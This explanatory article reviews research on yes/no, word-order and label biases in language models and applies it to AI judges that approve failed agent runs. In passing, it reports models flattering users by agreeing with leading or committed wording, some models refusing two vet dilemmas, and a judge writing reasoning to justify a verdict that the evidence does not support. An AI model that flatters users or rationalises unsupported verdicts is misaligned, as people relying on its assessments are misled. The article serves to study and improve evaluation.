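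The answer format can also produce negative judgments without a reversed question. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to judge value statements and the sentiment of texts, either by choosing between two answers or by using a continuous scale. The models gave more negative judgments with two answers than with the scale. In the sentiment task "negative" described the text, so the result does not separate a lean towards the word "no" from a lean towards negative judgments in general.

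### Why one model says "yes" and another says "no"

Bhatt and Ivanova tested 16 fairly small open models from four families. They used questions whose correct answers were half yes and half no, so that a surplus of either word would be easy to see. One dataset, COMPS, tests general knowledge with questions such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" The other, EWoK, gives a short context before each question. For example, the context might be that Chao is making Yan's job easier, and the question might be whether Chao is helping Yan.

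Models in the same family leaned the same way on a given dataset and prompt, but a family's lean could change when either the dataset or the prompt did. When the prompt contained only the question, all four families leaned towards yes on COMPS, but three of them leaned towards no on EWoK. Adding an instruction and two worked examples, one answered yes and one no, changed the MPT family's lean on COMPS from yes to no, so knowing that a judge is an MPT model isn't enough to predict which way it will lean.

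*RBCorr*, a follow-up by Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), tested 12 newer models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families on 6,600 yes-no questions, again with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" correct answers. The results were more consistent across models than in the earlier study. With two worked examples in the prompt, the models generally leaned moderately towards "no", and larger models usually leaned less.

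A lean towards yes or no can hide a model's ability to answer. On simple reading questions, such as where Julie is after travelling to the park, the 8B version of Llama 3.1 gave the same answer about 91% of the time and was right only 59% of the time. Subtracting its average preference for each word, measured on 100 questions with known answers, raised accuracy to about 88%. The model had often told the cases apart, but its preference for one word overrode the difference. However, only about 10% of such corrections kept at least 80% of their benefit when transferred to another model or prompt, and 22% did so on another dataset.

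The tendency to answer yes or no also varies by model generation. Parikh asked 106 models, released over about four years, to confirm choices such as what to name a cat. Parikh asked about each option once, with questions such as "Is Luna the better choice?", so a model that consistently chose one name would answer yes half the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered yes 91% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 24% of the time.

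Those figures also depend on whether the prompt lists both options and how it words the question. On average, the models said yes 48% of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?" When the prompt first listed both names, the figure fell to 31%, and when the question became "Should I go with Luna?" it rose to 71%. These differences can arise without any preference for the word "yes" or "no", since a model may reasonably decline to call either name better while considering both good enough. The same models would look balanced, inclined towards "no" or inclined towards "yes", depending on the wording a researcher chose.

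Parikh then compared the plain question with one that sought confirmation, "Luna is the better choice, right?" The table shows how the second wording changed the share of yes answers in an older and a newer model from each of six families.

| Family | Older model | Change (points) | Newer model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4 | GPT-6.1 Sol | −28 |
| Claude | Claude 3 Haiku | +7 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −39 |
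| Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | −9 |
| Grok | Grok 4.20 | +5 | Grok 4.7 | −3 |
| Qwen | Qwen 2.5 72B | +16 | Qwen 3.8 2.4T | −5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 | 0 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | +4 |

Most of the older models' increases in agreement are not statistically significant individually, but across the 59 models in these families, later releases tended to agree less. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, much of the older models' extra agreement disappeared, which suggests that part of it came from a bias towards the word "yes". The newer models' resistance to agreeing remained, so a bias against the word "yes" cannot explain it.

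Some signs of what a user wants still sway the newer models. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points across all of them. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" also increased agreement in nearly every model. A developer who tested a judge only with "The agent succeeded, right?" could mistake resistance to that wording for resistance to pressure in general.

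Earlier research on yes and no answers is weak evidence about today's models. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a 2024 study by Tjuatja and colleagues found that nine models generally did not reproduce human survey biases. Braun points out that this study reworded its questions with phrases such as "wouldn't you say", to which a "yes" can be ambiguous, and that it had only 176 questions on acquiescence. The 2026 paper tested current models, including ones that reason before answering, and still found strong leans towards yes and towards no.

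The studies also obtain answers differently. Bhatt and Ivanova compared the probabilities that a model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, which forces an answer even from a model that would have written something else. Braun and Parikh let the models write their replies. A model that usually begins with an explanation might lean differently under the two methods, but the studies also used different models and questions, so they cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

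### What causes a lean?

A model might start out with a preference for "yes" if the word were more common than "no" in training text. Bhatt and Ivanova tested a version of this idea in 2025. They measured how likely each model was to produce "Yes" or "No" at the start of a text, before it had seen any question, and subtracted that preference from its later answers. If a general preference for one word had caused the lean, the subtraction should have removed it.

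This correction removed about 56% of the average lean on COMPS when the prompt included examples. In the other three combinations of dataset and prompt, it overshot and reversed the average lean. Subtracting the average preference measured on other questions from the same dataset worked much better, removing roughly 91% to 106% of the lean. The preference therefore depends heavily on the kind of question, which is evidence against a fixed preference for one word. It does not rule out an influence of word frequency, because the probability of "Yes" at the start of a text may differ greatly from its frequency after a question. A better test would be to count how often "Yes" and "No" follow similar questions in the training text, then change those proportions in training.

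Bhatt and Ivanova also infer that acquiescence in people is mainly social, since models trained on human text do not consistently show it. The inference is plausible but indirect. Written text differs from the conversations in which children learn to answer questions, so it may lack the pattern that the word-frequency explanation requires.

To make a chat model, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version leaned strongly towards "no" and towards inaction. The version without further training did not, and neither did Centaur, which researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that training for chat caused the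 lean in moral advice, but the comparison covers only one model family and does not identify which part of the training was responsible.

On factual questions the effect went the other way. In both of Bhatt and Ivanova's studies, instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions, were less biased on average than their original versions. The two findings are compatible if further training teaches models to answer factual questions by their content but also makes them cautious about endorsing an action. Nobody has tested that explanation by asking the same series of models both kinds of question.

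Parikh followed four open models through their training, three of them stage by stage. Before further training, none agreed noticeably more with "maybe?" than with "right?", but afterwards they agreed 10 to 28 points more with "maybe?" None developed the resistance to "right?" seen in recent commercial models. That resistance may come from a difference in training, but newer models are also more capable, and we can't tell from the open models which difference matters.

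A model that cannot find support for a claim may cautiously default to "no". Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this more directly than anyone has tested the other two causes. For each of four models, they sorted questions from seven datasets into those the model could answer correctly, those it got wrong and those it lacked the knowledge to answer.

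They then asked each question in a yes-no form and in a form with two lettered statements, one corresponding to yes and the other to no. For each form they calculated

Δ = accuracy when the correct answer is no − accuracy when it is yes.

A model that says "no" too often has a positive Δ. The measure of the lean is half the difference between Δ for the yes-no form and Δ for the lettered form. If a model tends to choose the negative statement in both forms, the subtraction removes that shared tendency and leaves the part specific to answering "yes" or "no".

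When knowledge was missing, the measure showed a lean towards "no" in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The lean was generally weaker when the model had relevant knowledge, even if that knowledge was wrong. Giving the model a passage with the necessary facts also reduced the lean. This is stronger evidence than the results from sorting by knowledge, because the researchers changed the available information and saw the answers change.

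Offering "unanswerable" as a third choice also helped. Among questions for which Qwen 2.5 7B lacked knowledge and the correct answer was yes, the model switched 94% of its "no" answers to "unanswerable", but only 30% of its "yes" answers. Apparently, it had often used "no" in place of "I don't know". However, models also switched some correct answers to "unanswerable".

Missing knowledge does not fully explain the lean towards no. For three of the four models, labelling the answers "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" usually reduced the surplus of negative answers, although the labels added no information. Asking a model to reason step by step usually made the lean worse. Larger models did not always lean less, since GPT-4o showed a stronger lean than Mistral 7B. Song and colleagues did not test how training produces the lean.

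A success detector can lack knowledge in the same way if the screenshots never show the price list. If it then defaulted to "no", it would reject runs when asked whether they succeeded, but Andrade and colleagues' judges often approved failed runs when asked that question.

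## Is it the word, the order of the options or the verdict that moves the answer?

The word, the order of the options and the verdict can all move the answer, and models differ in which matters most. In Huang's tests on moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided both the word "yes" and whichever option came first. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased when it answered yes or no, but when letters replaced those words, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed. Testing a single reversed pair is not enough to separate these influences.

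### What coincides in a "yes"

A model that answers "yes" to both "Did the agent succeed? Answer yes or no" and "Did the agent fail? Answer yes or no" could be favoring the word "yes", the first option or agreement with the question. Reversing the question doesn't distinguish these preferences, because in both versions "yes" is the same word, comes first and affirms what the question proposes.

Huang uses "verdict" for the affirming or denying role of an answer, which is different from the verdict on the agent.

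Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had to resolve a similar ambiguity in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*. They asked Llama 2 7B whether snippets of film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". The model labelled 100% of the positive snippets correctly but only 15% of the negative ones. It might have preferred positive judgments, the last option or the letter B.

The model began to favour "Negative" when that answer was labelled B, so it did not simply prefer positive judgments. It still favoured B when B was moved to the top of the list, so it did not simply prefer the last option either. Changing the labels to P and N gave 75% accuracy on positive snippets and 96% on negative ones. If "positive" stands for success, the false positive rate fell from 0.85 to 0.04, the true positive rate fell from 1.00 to 0.75 and Youden's J rose from 0.15 to 0.71. The new prompt also listed "Positive" first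 and used the initials of the two answers as labels, so removing the letter B may not explain all of the improvement.

Without swaps like these, we can't tell why a model prefers one answer. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, Bhatt and Ivanova found a strong general preference for option "1", and Llama 3.1 8B never chose "2". The preference could be for the numeral or for the first position.

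### Separating the judgment from the pull

Huang compares answers to "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" The same algebra can be adapted to success judging by replacing "approve" with "succeed" and "oppose" with "fail". For a particular run, let p+ be the chance that the judge answers "yes" to "did it succeed?" and p− the chance that it answers "no" to "did it fail?" Both answers mean success. Then

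z = p+ + p− − 1 and b = p+ − p−.

Here z estimates the judgment and b measures the effect of the wording. Suppose the judge would call the run a success with probability j on the evidence alone, and the answer format adds w to the chance of a "yes" to either question. Then p+ = j + w. A higher chance of "yes" to "did it fail?" means a lower chance of "no", so p− = j − w. Adding p+ and p− cancels w and gives z = 2j − 1, while subtracting p− from p+ cancels j and gives b = 2w.

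Suppose the judge answers yes to "did it succeed?" 80% of the time and yes to "did it fail?" 45% of the time. Then p+ = 0.80 and p− = 0.55, so z = 0.35 and b = 0.25. The positive z means the judge leans towards calling the run a success. If its verdicts were evenly balanced, z would be 0, and if it always called the run a success, z would be 1. The judge also leans towards "yes", which makes up 62.5% of its answers across the two questions. That is 12.5 points above half, and b is twice this excess, which is the same measure calculated earlier for the judges that Hwang and colleagues tested.

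This made-up example also changes the order of the options. The first row repeats the figures above, and the second shows the same judge after the prompt changes to "Answer no or yes".

| Order of the options | p+ | p− | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes or no" | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| "no or yes" | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

A preference for the word "yes" raises b in both rows. A preference for the first option raises b when "yes" comes first and lowers it when "no" does. The word's share of the original 0.25 is therefore the average of the two values, (0.25 + 0.05)/2 = 0.15, and the position's share is half their difference, (0.25 − 0.05)/2 = 0.10.

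The word's share still mixes a preference for the word "yes" with a pull towards affirming the question, because "yes" always affirms it. Having the model answer with letters can separate the two. One prompt might ask, "Did the agent succeed? Answer A for yes or B for no." Varying whether the question is about success or failure, which letter stands for yes and which option comes first gives eight prompts. Because A stands for yes in half of them and the affirmative option comes first in half, a preference for a letter or a position cancels out. Any remaining surplus of affirmative answers shows a pull towards affirming. If 71% of the answers are affirmative, the pull is 2 × 0.71 − 1 = 0.42, on the same scale as b.

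### Two patterns in moral dilemmas

Huang applied this method to twenty moral dilemmas, taken mostly unchanged from Cheung and colleagues. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run with different reasoning settings to make 23 configurations, answered 1.35 million prompts. The main analysis uses eighteen of the dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two, which were about a vet.

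The table covers the eight models that Huang tested with reasoning switched off. Negative numbers mean a pull towards "no", the second option or denying what the question proposes. The contrast is b when "yes" comes first, and it equals the sum of the word and position columns apart from rounding.

| Model, without reasoning | Yes-no contrast | Word | Position | Affirming, with A/B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
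| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

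Sonnet 4.5 said "no" to nearly everything, whether asked if it approved or if it opposed. Putting "no" first would reduce the contrast from −0.91 to about −0.48, because the effect of position would then oppose the effect of the word. When it answered with letters, it no longer tended to deny, but it chose B about 70% of the time whatever B meant. Opus 5 chose B about 66% of the time, so the letter preference that Papadatos and Freedman found in Llama 2 also occurs in much newer models. The Sonnet 4.5 figures are less certain than the others because about a fifth of its yes-no replies were unusable and its letter results cover only eleven dilemmas.

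Luna shows the opposite pattern. Its yes-no contrast was only −0.08, so an ordinary reversed pair would have made it look nearly neutral. When it answered with letters, about 71% of its answers affirmed the question. Replacing the letters with the numerals 1 and 2 or with plus and minus signs gave similar results, +0.38 and +0.39, so its tendency to affirm does not depend on the letters A and B.

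Huang interprets this as a strong tendency to affirm, which the yes-no format hides. To cancel that tendency, Luna would need an aversion to the word "yes" of about −0.45, but two further sets of prompts give little sign of one. When the labels were the Chinese words for yes and no, which could stand for either meaning, Luna had almost no preference between them (+0.02). With "I do" and "I do not", it preferred "I do" by 0.29. Letter labels may instead have made Luna more inclined to affirm than it is in a yes-no format.

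The pull also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang reran three configurations with pairs of questions about opposite actions, instead of "approve" and "oppose" for the same action. Luna's pull towards affirming fell to between +0.07 and +0.13 across the three sets of labels, too small to distinguish from zero, while its yes-no contrast grew from −0.08 to −0.35. Random variation is unlikely to explain these changes. Luna gave the same answer to only 86% of identical prompts repeated days or weeks apart, but its average judgment on them changed by just 0.001.

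For a success detector, "Did the agent fail?" is closer to the approve-oppose version because it changes only the key word, while "Is anything that the task required missing?" is closer to the version about opposite actions. If one developer reversed the question the first way and another the second way, they could find different biases in the same judge.

In a later study, *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) tested eight models in six languages on up to 105 moral stories. In plain yes-no questions, every combination of model and language leaned towards "no", and on average about 39% of answers were "yes". When the models chose between two lettered statements, they leaned towards the one that contained the word in the question. For example, if the question asked whether an act was wrong, they leaned towards the statement that it was wrong. The same models can therefore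 avoid "yes" and still favour what a question proposes, which makes Huang's account of Luna more plausible.

That pull is also a problem for lettered success questions. A judge asked "Did the agent succeed?" and told to choose between "A. The agent succeeded" and "B. The agent failed" may favour A because it repeats "succeed". Swapping the order of the statements would not remove the effect, because "The agent succeeded" would still match the question in either position. The question would also have to alternate between "Did the agent succeed?" and "Did the agent fail?"

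Huang and colleagues also found that negative questions can change a model's opening "yes" or "no" without changing its judgment. The opening word contradicted the rest of the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" People also use "yes" and "no" inconsistently after such questions. A parser that reads only the first word would be unreliable after "Didn't the agent succeed?", even if the judge assessed every run correctly.

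Position effects are also hard to predict from one format to another. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to side with users, found that the order of the options mostly mattered little. But GPT-5-mini shifted 23.3 points towards the last option when answering yes or no, and 15.8 points towards the first when restating its view in its own words.

### Does reasoning remove the pull?

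Reasoning before answering reduced the largest yes-no contrasts. Sonnet 4.5's went from −0.91 to −0.22, Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42 and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04. The preference for the letter B also nearly disappeared in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5. In other models, reasoning removed one bias but left another, or made the contrast larger.

At its maximum setting, Sonnet 4.6 typically wrote about 650 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. Its position pull shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its word pull stayed at about −0.15. Reasoning may not explain all of the change in position pull, because Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers two weeks after the others. In a separate check without reasoning, a related measure of order effects in Sonnet 4.6 halved between June and August, although the model's name did not change. The yes-no contrast in that check stayed the same to three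 decimal places. A developer who measures a hosted judge's lean once cannot assume that it will stay the same.

GPT-5.4 mini was less neutral with reasoning. Its contrast was +0.01 without reasoning, +0.19 with low effort and +0.11 with high effort. Luna's contrast barely changed across the same settings (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its tendency to affirm in the letter format fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. Testing Luna only with reversed yes-no questions would not have revealed this drop.

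Some models also did not reason when asked to. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls and Sonnet 5 used none in 99.1%. When Huang allowed Sonnet 4.6 up to 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven. Results from these settings are therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, and a judge's configuration file does not show whether the judge reasoned about a run.

### Why borderline cases flip

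The same pull has a larger effect when the model is undecided. Huang describes this with two equations:

p+ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p− = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model's underlying view, θ, runs from −1 to +1. Huang estimated it from 24 questions per dilemma that asked for a numerical rating instead of yes or no. The wording causes a shift of size m, and s sets how gradually the answer changes as θ changes. When s is small, even a slight preference gives nearly the same answer every time.

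For a success detector, θ would measure how strongly the trajectory points to success. A phone-case run whose screenshots never show the price list might have a θ near 0, while one that clearly shows the cheapest opaque case in the cart might have a θ near 0.8. The table uses m = 0.1 and s = 0.2.

| θ | "Yes" to "did it succeed?" | "No" to "did it fail?" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
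| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

With these values, the wording often determines the answer on a borderline run but hardly matters on a clear one. Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern on the individual dilemmas. Its two answers agreed when it strongly favoured one side and differed widely on the close dilemmas, with the shift always towards "no".

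A larger word shift affects clear cases too. For Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, Huang estimated a word shift of m = −0.42, with s = 0.375, which gives a difference of about −0.50 at θ = 0 and still −0.23 at θ = 0.8. How much clear evidence reduces the effect depends on the size of m relative to θ and s.

Always returning the most probable answer would not solve the problem. If p+ and p− are the judge's own probabilities, the judge would then answer "yes" to the success question whenever θ is above −m, and "no" to the failure question whenever θ is above m. Every run with θ between −m and m would get contradictory answers, and the same ones each time the questions are repeated. All other runs would get consistent answers.

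The average contrast also depends on which cases are in the test. With m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the average difference is only 0.04 in a test of 90 clear runs at θ = 0.8 and 10 borderline runs at θ = 0, even though the difference on the borderline runs is 0.24.

Three of Huang's configurations had small contrasts for different reasons. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, so any word pull had a good chance to appear, yet its estimated m was only −0.03. But the data are compatible with values from −0.12 to +0.09, and the letter format showed a pull towards affirming. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and its pulls towards "no" and towards the first option partly cancelled. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the dilemmas could reveal little about its m.

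Huang tested the equations by predicting Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new dilemmas before seeing any of its yes-no answers to them. The predicted average word pull was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. For position, the prediction was −0.37 and the result was −0.32, but reusing the old average of −0.33 would have been more accurate. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. The equations explain why close cases are more vulnerable, but they are not accurate enough for a developer to predict which runs will flip.

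### From moral dilemmas to task success

The method can be applied to success judging more safely than the numerical results can. Even the direction of the lean is unreliable, since it varied among the factual, legal and probability questions discussed earlier.

If "succeeded" and "failed" are exact opposites, a judge that contradicts itself has answered one of the two questions wrongly, whereas a model can contradict itself on a moral dilemma without being wrong about any fact. Han and Kim point out that the rate of contradiction therefore gives a lower limit on the error without any human labels. If 10% of reversed pairs are inconsistent, the error rates on the two questions must average at least 5%.

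*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to success judging. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics, science, general-knowledge and trivia questions. They were then asked about their own answers, with either "Is the proposed answer correct?" or "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" Some other prompts kept the first question but reversed the labels, so that "No" meant correct.

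Jang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the models' verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.67 under the "incorrect" question and 0.62 when "No" meant correct. Across these two conditions and two similar label reversals, AUROC averaged 0.13 lower than with ordinary prompts.

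A constant lean toward one answer cannot explain that fall. If a wording adds the same shift to every case, as m does in Huang's equations, the ranking of the scores stays the same, so AUROC does not change. These models must have reversed some answers correctly and others incorrectly, or reversed them to different degrees. Bellibatlu makes a related distinction between handling reversed polarity, which the paper calls a comprehension task, and staying consistent across equivalent wordings.

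The models' internal activity still contained most of the information about which answers were right. Jang and colleagues trained a simple predictor on that activity under the ordinary question, and it reached an AUROC of 0.82. Its AUROC fell to 0.65 under the "incorrect" question but recovered to 0.80 when they removed the parts of the activity that varied with the instructions. The disruption appeared mainly in the later layers, after the judgment was already readable. Pushing the activity in the direction the predictor used also changed the verdicts, which is some evidence that the models rely on this information when they answer.

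The value of b can help distinguish a misread "fail" from a lean. If a judge reads "fail" as "succeed", b is close to +1 on clear successes, −1 on clear failures and 0 on evenly balanced runs. A lean instead gives b the same sign throughout and has its largest effect near the middle, as with Sonnet 4.5 on the dilemmas.

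## Do judges approve failed agents because of how they are asked?

The way judges are asked probably explains only part of why they approve failed agents. When Andrade and colleagues removed "partial success" from the labels a judge could choose, it approved 64% of failed web runs, but it still approved 53% when that label was available. Because the judge was choosing between labels, it had no yes-no question to agree with.

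### How many failed runs the judges approved

The runs came from two benchmarks. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted the 910 web tasks of VisualWebArena and succeeded on 47%. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that operates desktop programs from screenshots, attempted the 369 tasks of OSWorld and succeeded on 22%. Each judge saw the whole trajectory as alternating screenshots and actions, with instructions not to assume that the work was correct or incorrect. The benchmarks' scripts supplied the correct verdicts.

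The table pools both benchmarks. "Thinking" means that the model reasoned at length before answering. The o1 row covers only the web tasks.

| Judge | TPR (%) | TNR (%) | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96 | 34 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96 | 40 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 96 | 42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92 | 44 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93 | 51 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 92 | 53 | 0.45 |
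| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 55 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92 | 57 | 0.49 |
| o1, thinking | 80 | 62 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 92 | 64 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 64 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 Nano, thinking | 84 | 65 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini, thinking | 88 | 71 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 86 | 78 | 0.64 |

Every judge recognised successes more often than failures. The paper's text gives the lowest failure-detection rates as about 50%, but its tables show rates as low as 34%, and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Lite on the web tasks alone. GPT-5 is well behind today's best models, so current judges may do better than any of these.

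GPT-5's approval rate was 10 points lower than GPT-4.1 Mini's for successful runs and 38 points lower for failed runs, so its verdicts separated the two better. A weaker tendency to answer "success" could account for much of that improvement, because such a tendency has more room to raise the approval rate for failures than for successes.

Some of the approved "failures" may have been successes. The repaired VisualWebArena scripts missed 8% of the successes in the human-labelled runs. If they missed the same share here, Gemini 2.5 Flash's approval rate for failures on web tasks would fall only slightly, from 53% to about 50%.

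### What reasoning and voting changed

Andrade and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare ways of running the same judge. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Web TPR | Web TNR | Desktop TPR | Desktop TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning before the label | 91 | 44 | 97 | 60 |
| Written reasoning first | 90 | 47 | 97 | 63 |
| Written reasoning, majority of eight answers | 92 | 48 | 97 | 62 |
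| Thinking | 90 | 55 | 95 | 73 |
| Thinking, majority of eight answers | 91 | 55 | 95 | 71 |
| Rubric from earlier work on web tasks | 83 | 53 | – | – |

Asking for written reasoning raised the true negative rate by only 3 points. Thinking added another 8 to 10 points, but the judge still approved 45% of the failed web runs. The rubric, which describes what counts as success for three kinds of web task, made the judge stricter but no better at telling successful runs from failed ones. Youden's J was 0.36 with the rubric and 0.37 with the ordinary prompt and written reasoning.

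Reasoning may help so little because the judge often uses it to defend a verdict that the agent's trajectory doesn't support. In one case, the judge approved an answer that nothing in the trajectory backed up.

Voting should help if the judge's errors are independent. On successful web runs, 91% of its individual answers were correct. If each answer had an independent 9% chance of being wrong, a majority of eight would be right more than 99% of the time. The actual majority was right 92% of the time because the judge was making the same mistakes on the same runs. On failed web runs, only 48% of individual answers were correct, so a typical vote started from roughly even odds, which taking a majority does not improve.

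### What changing the scale and the labels did

Andrade and colleagues then tested the same judge with 28 scoring templates, which used labels, scores from 1 to 10, or a list of options. They also shuffled and reversed the order of the criteria, rephrased the labels and changed the sentence structure. They report that the judge's verdicts stayed clustered at the favourable end of the scale, "largely independent of interventions".

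A preference for the first option is unlikely to be the main cause of this judge's false approvals. The ordinary prompt lists "success" first, but changing the order did not remove the false approvals, and one of the templates lists "completely incorrect" first of five options. The finding is about the overall spread of verdicts, so position could still have a smaller effect.

The scores are more informative because they involve neither a "yes" nor a success label. One template asks for a number from 1 to 10, with a high number meaning confidence that the work is correct. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, 74% of the scores were in the top tenth of the scale, on tasks where the agent succeeded 47% of the time. The researchers chose the cut-off between success and failure using 605 runs with known outcomes. Even so, the judge approved 92% of successes and 63% of failures, almost exactly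 the same rates as with two labels.

The judge also seldom chose "uncertain" when a template offered it, even on ambiguous runs. The models that Song and colleagues tested often answered "no" in place of "I don't know", but this judge didn't default to "no".

The number of labels made the clearest difference. On web tasks, the judge caught 36% of failures with two labels and 47% with three, and it approved 90% of successes both times. Across about 480 failed runs, using three labels led to roughly 53 fewer false approvals.

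The definitions suggest why a middle option would have this effect. "Success" means that the agent did everything necessary, and "failure" means that its steps were mostly incorrect. A run that ends with an opaque phone case that isn't the cheapest falls between the two. The two-label version omits the middle definition, so the judge has to call this run either a failure or a success, and a success gets a reward of 1. If the judge has three labels, it can choose "partial success", which gets 0.

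Alternatively, the judge may detect the mistake but avoid the label "failure", and "partial success" gives it a milder way to reject the run. A two-label prompt that defined failure as anything short of full completion would help to separate these explanations. It should work as well as three labels if the problem is the gap between the definitions, but the judge should still approve too many runs if it is avoiding the word "failure".

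The third label made little difference on desktop tasks, perhaps because fewer of the failures there were near misses. The TNR rose from 61% to 63% and the TPR fell from 99% to 97%, so J stayed at 0.60. Scales with more than three levels brought no meaningful further improvement.

### Does the judge agree with the question or believe the agent?

As with the made-up phone-case judges, reversing the question would show whether a judge approves failed agents because it tends to answer yes or because it mistakes the failure for a success.

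Suppose 47% of runs succeed, and a judge asked "did it succeed?" approves 90% of the successes and 64% of the failures, as Gemini 2.5 Flash does with two labels. The table shows the expected results when the judge is instead asked "did it fail?" and the code inverts its answers.

| Why the judge approved failures | Successes approved | Failures approved | All runs reported as failed |
|---|---|---|---|
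| It agrees with the question | 26% | 0% | 88% |
| Half agreement, half belief | 58% | 32% | 56% |
| It believes the agent succeeded | 90% | 64% | 24% |

For the first row, suppose the judge says yes to 64% of all runs regardless of the evidence, and never mistakes a failure for a success in the other 36%. To reach a TPR of 90%, it must recognise 72% of the successes in that 36%, because 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.72 = 0.90. When the question is about failure, an automatic yes is a verdict that the agent failed, so the judge approves only 0.36 × 0.72 = 26% of the successes and none of the failures.

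In the second row, the automatic yes covers 32% of runs, and genuine misjudgement accounts for the other half of the false approvals. This judge reports 56% of runs as failed, close to the true 53%, but it rejects 42% of the successes and passes 32% of the failures. A developer who compared only the totals would think the judge was nearly perfect, so checking its accuracy requires comparing verdicts run by run.

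A judge that reads "fail" as "succeed" would approve 10% of successes and 36% of failures. Its false-positive rate would fall from 64% to 36%, so someone who looked only at the failures could mistake it for an agreeing judge. But its J would be −0.26, which means it would approve failures more often than successes.

The third row covers judges that misread the run and judges that approve when uncertain. Both kinds approve under either polarity, so this test can't tell them apart.

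### Which explanation the ablations favour

The ablations provide moderate evidence that the judge approves failed agents because it believes they succeeded. It approved more than half of the failures both when it had to choose between labels and when it gave a number. A tendency to say yes to yes-no questions can't explain either result.

The rate of false approvals also varied widely while the question stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 47% of the failures of a web agent built on the same model, but 63% of the failures of weaker agents built on Gemini 2.0 or GPT-4o. Run length made an even larger difference. On desktop tasks, the TNR averaged over three judges was 41% for runs of up to ten steps and 89% for runs of more than thirty. In those longer runs the agent had often obviously lost its way, for example by repeatedly opening irrelevant programs. If the judges had tended to answer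 "success" regardless of the evidence, the rate would have been about the same throughout. But a bias toward "success" that affects only unclear runs could produce this pattern, since the failures of strong agents are harder to see.

Andrade and colleagues also reduced false approvals by having the judge first describe how such a task is normally done, a method they call self-grounded verification. This result again suggests a problem with how the judge reads the run.

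Still, this evidence is much weaker than a reversed pair of questions would provide. All the template results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the studies of moral dilemmas showed that models differ greatly in how they lean. The score templates printed in the paper also all use 10 for work that is certainly correct. Huang and colleagues found that models favoured the statement containing the word in the question, so a judge asked for its confidence in the work's "correctness" might similarly favour high numbers. A scale on which 10 meant certain failure would test this.

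One template printed in the paper comes close to testing acquiescence directly. The judge marks each of five statements about the run true or false. Statement A is that the agent did everything necessary, and statement D is that its steps were mostly incorrect and the task is not accomplished. A judge that marked both true would be agreeing with whatever it read. The paper's written results describe how favourable the verdicts were overall, but not the share of runs on which judges marked both statements true.

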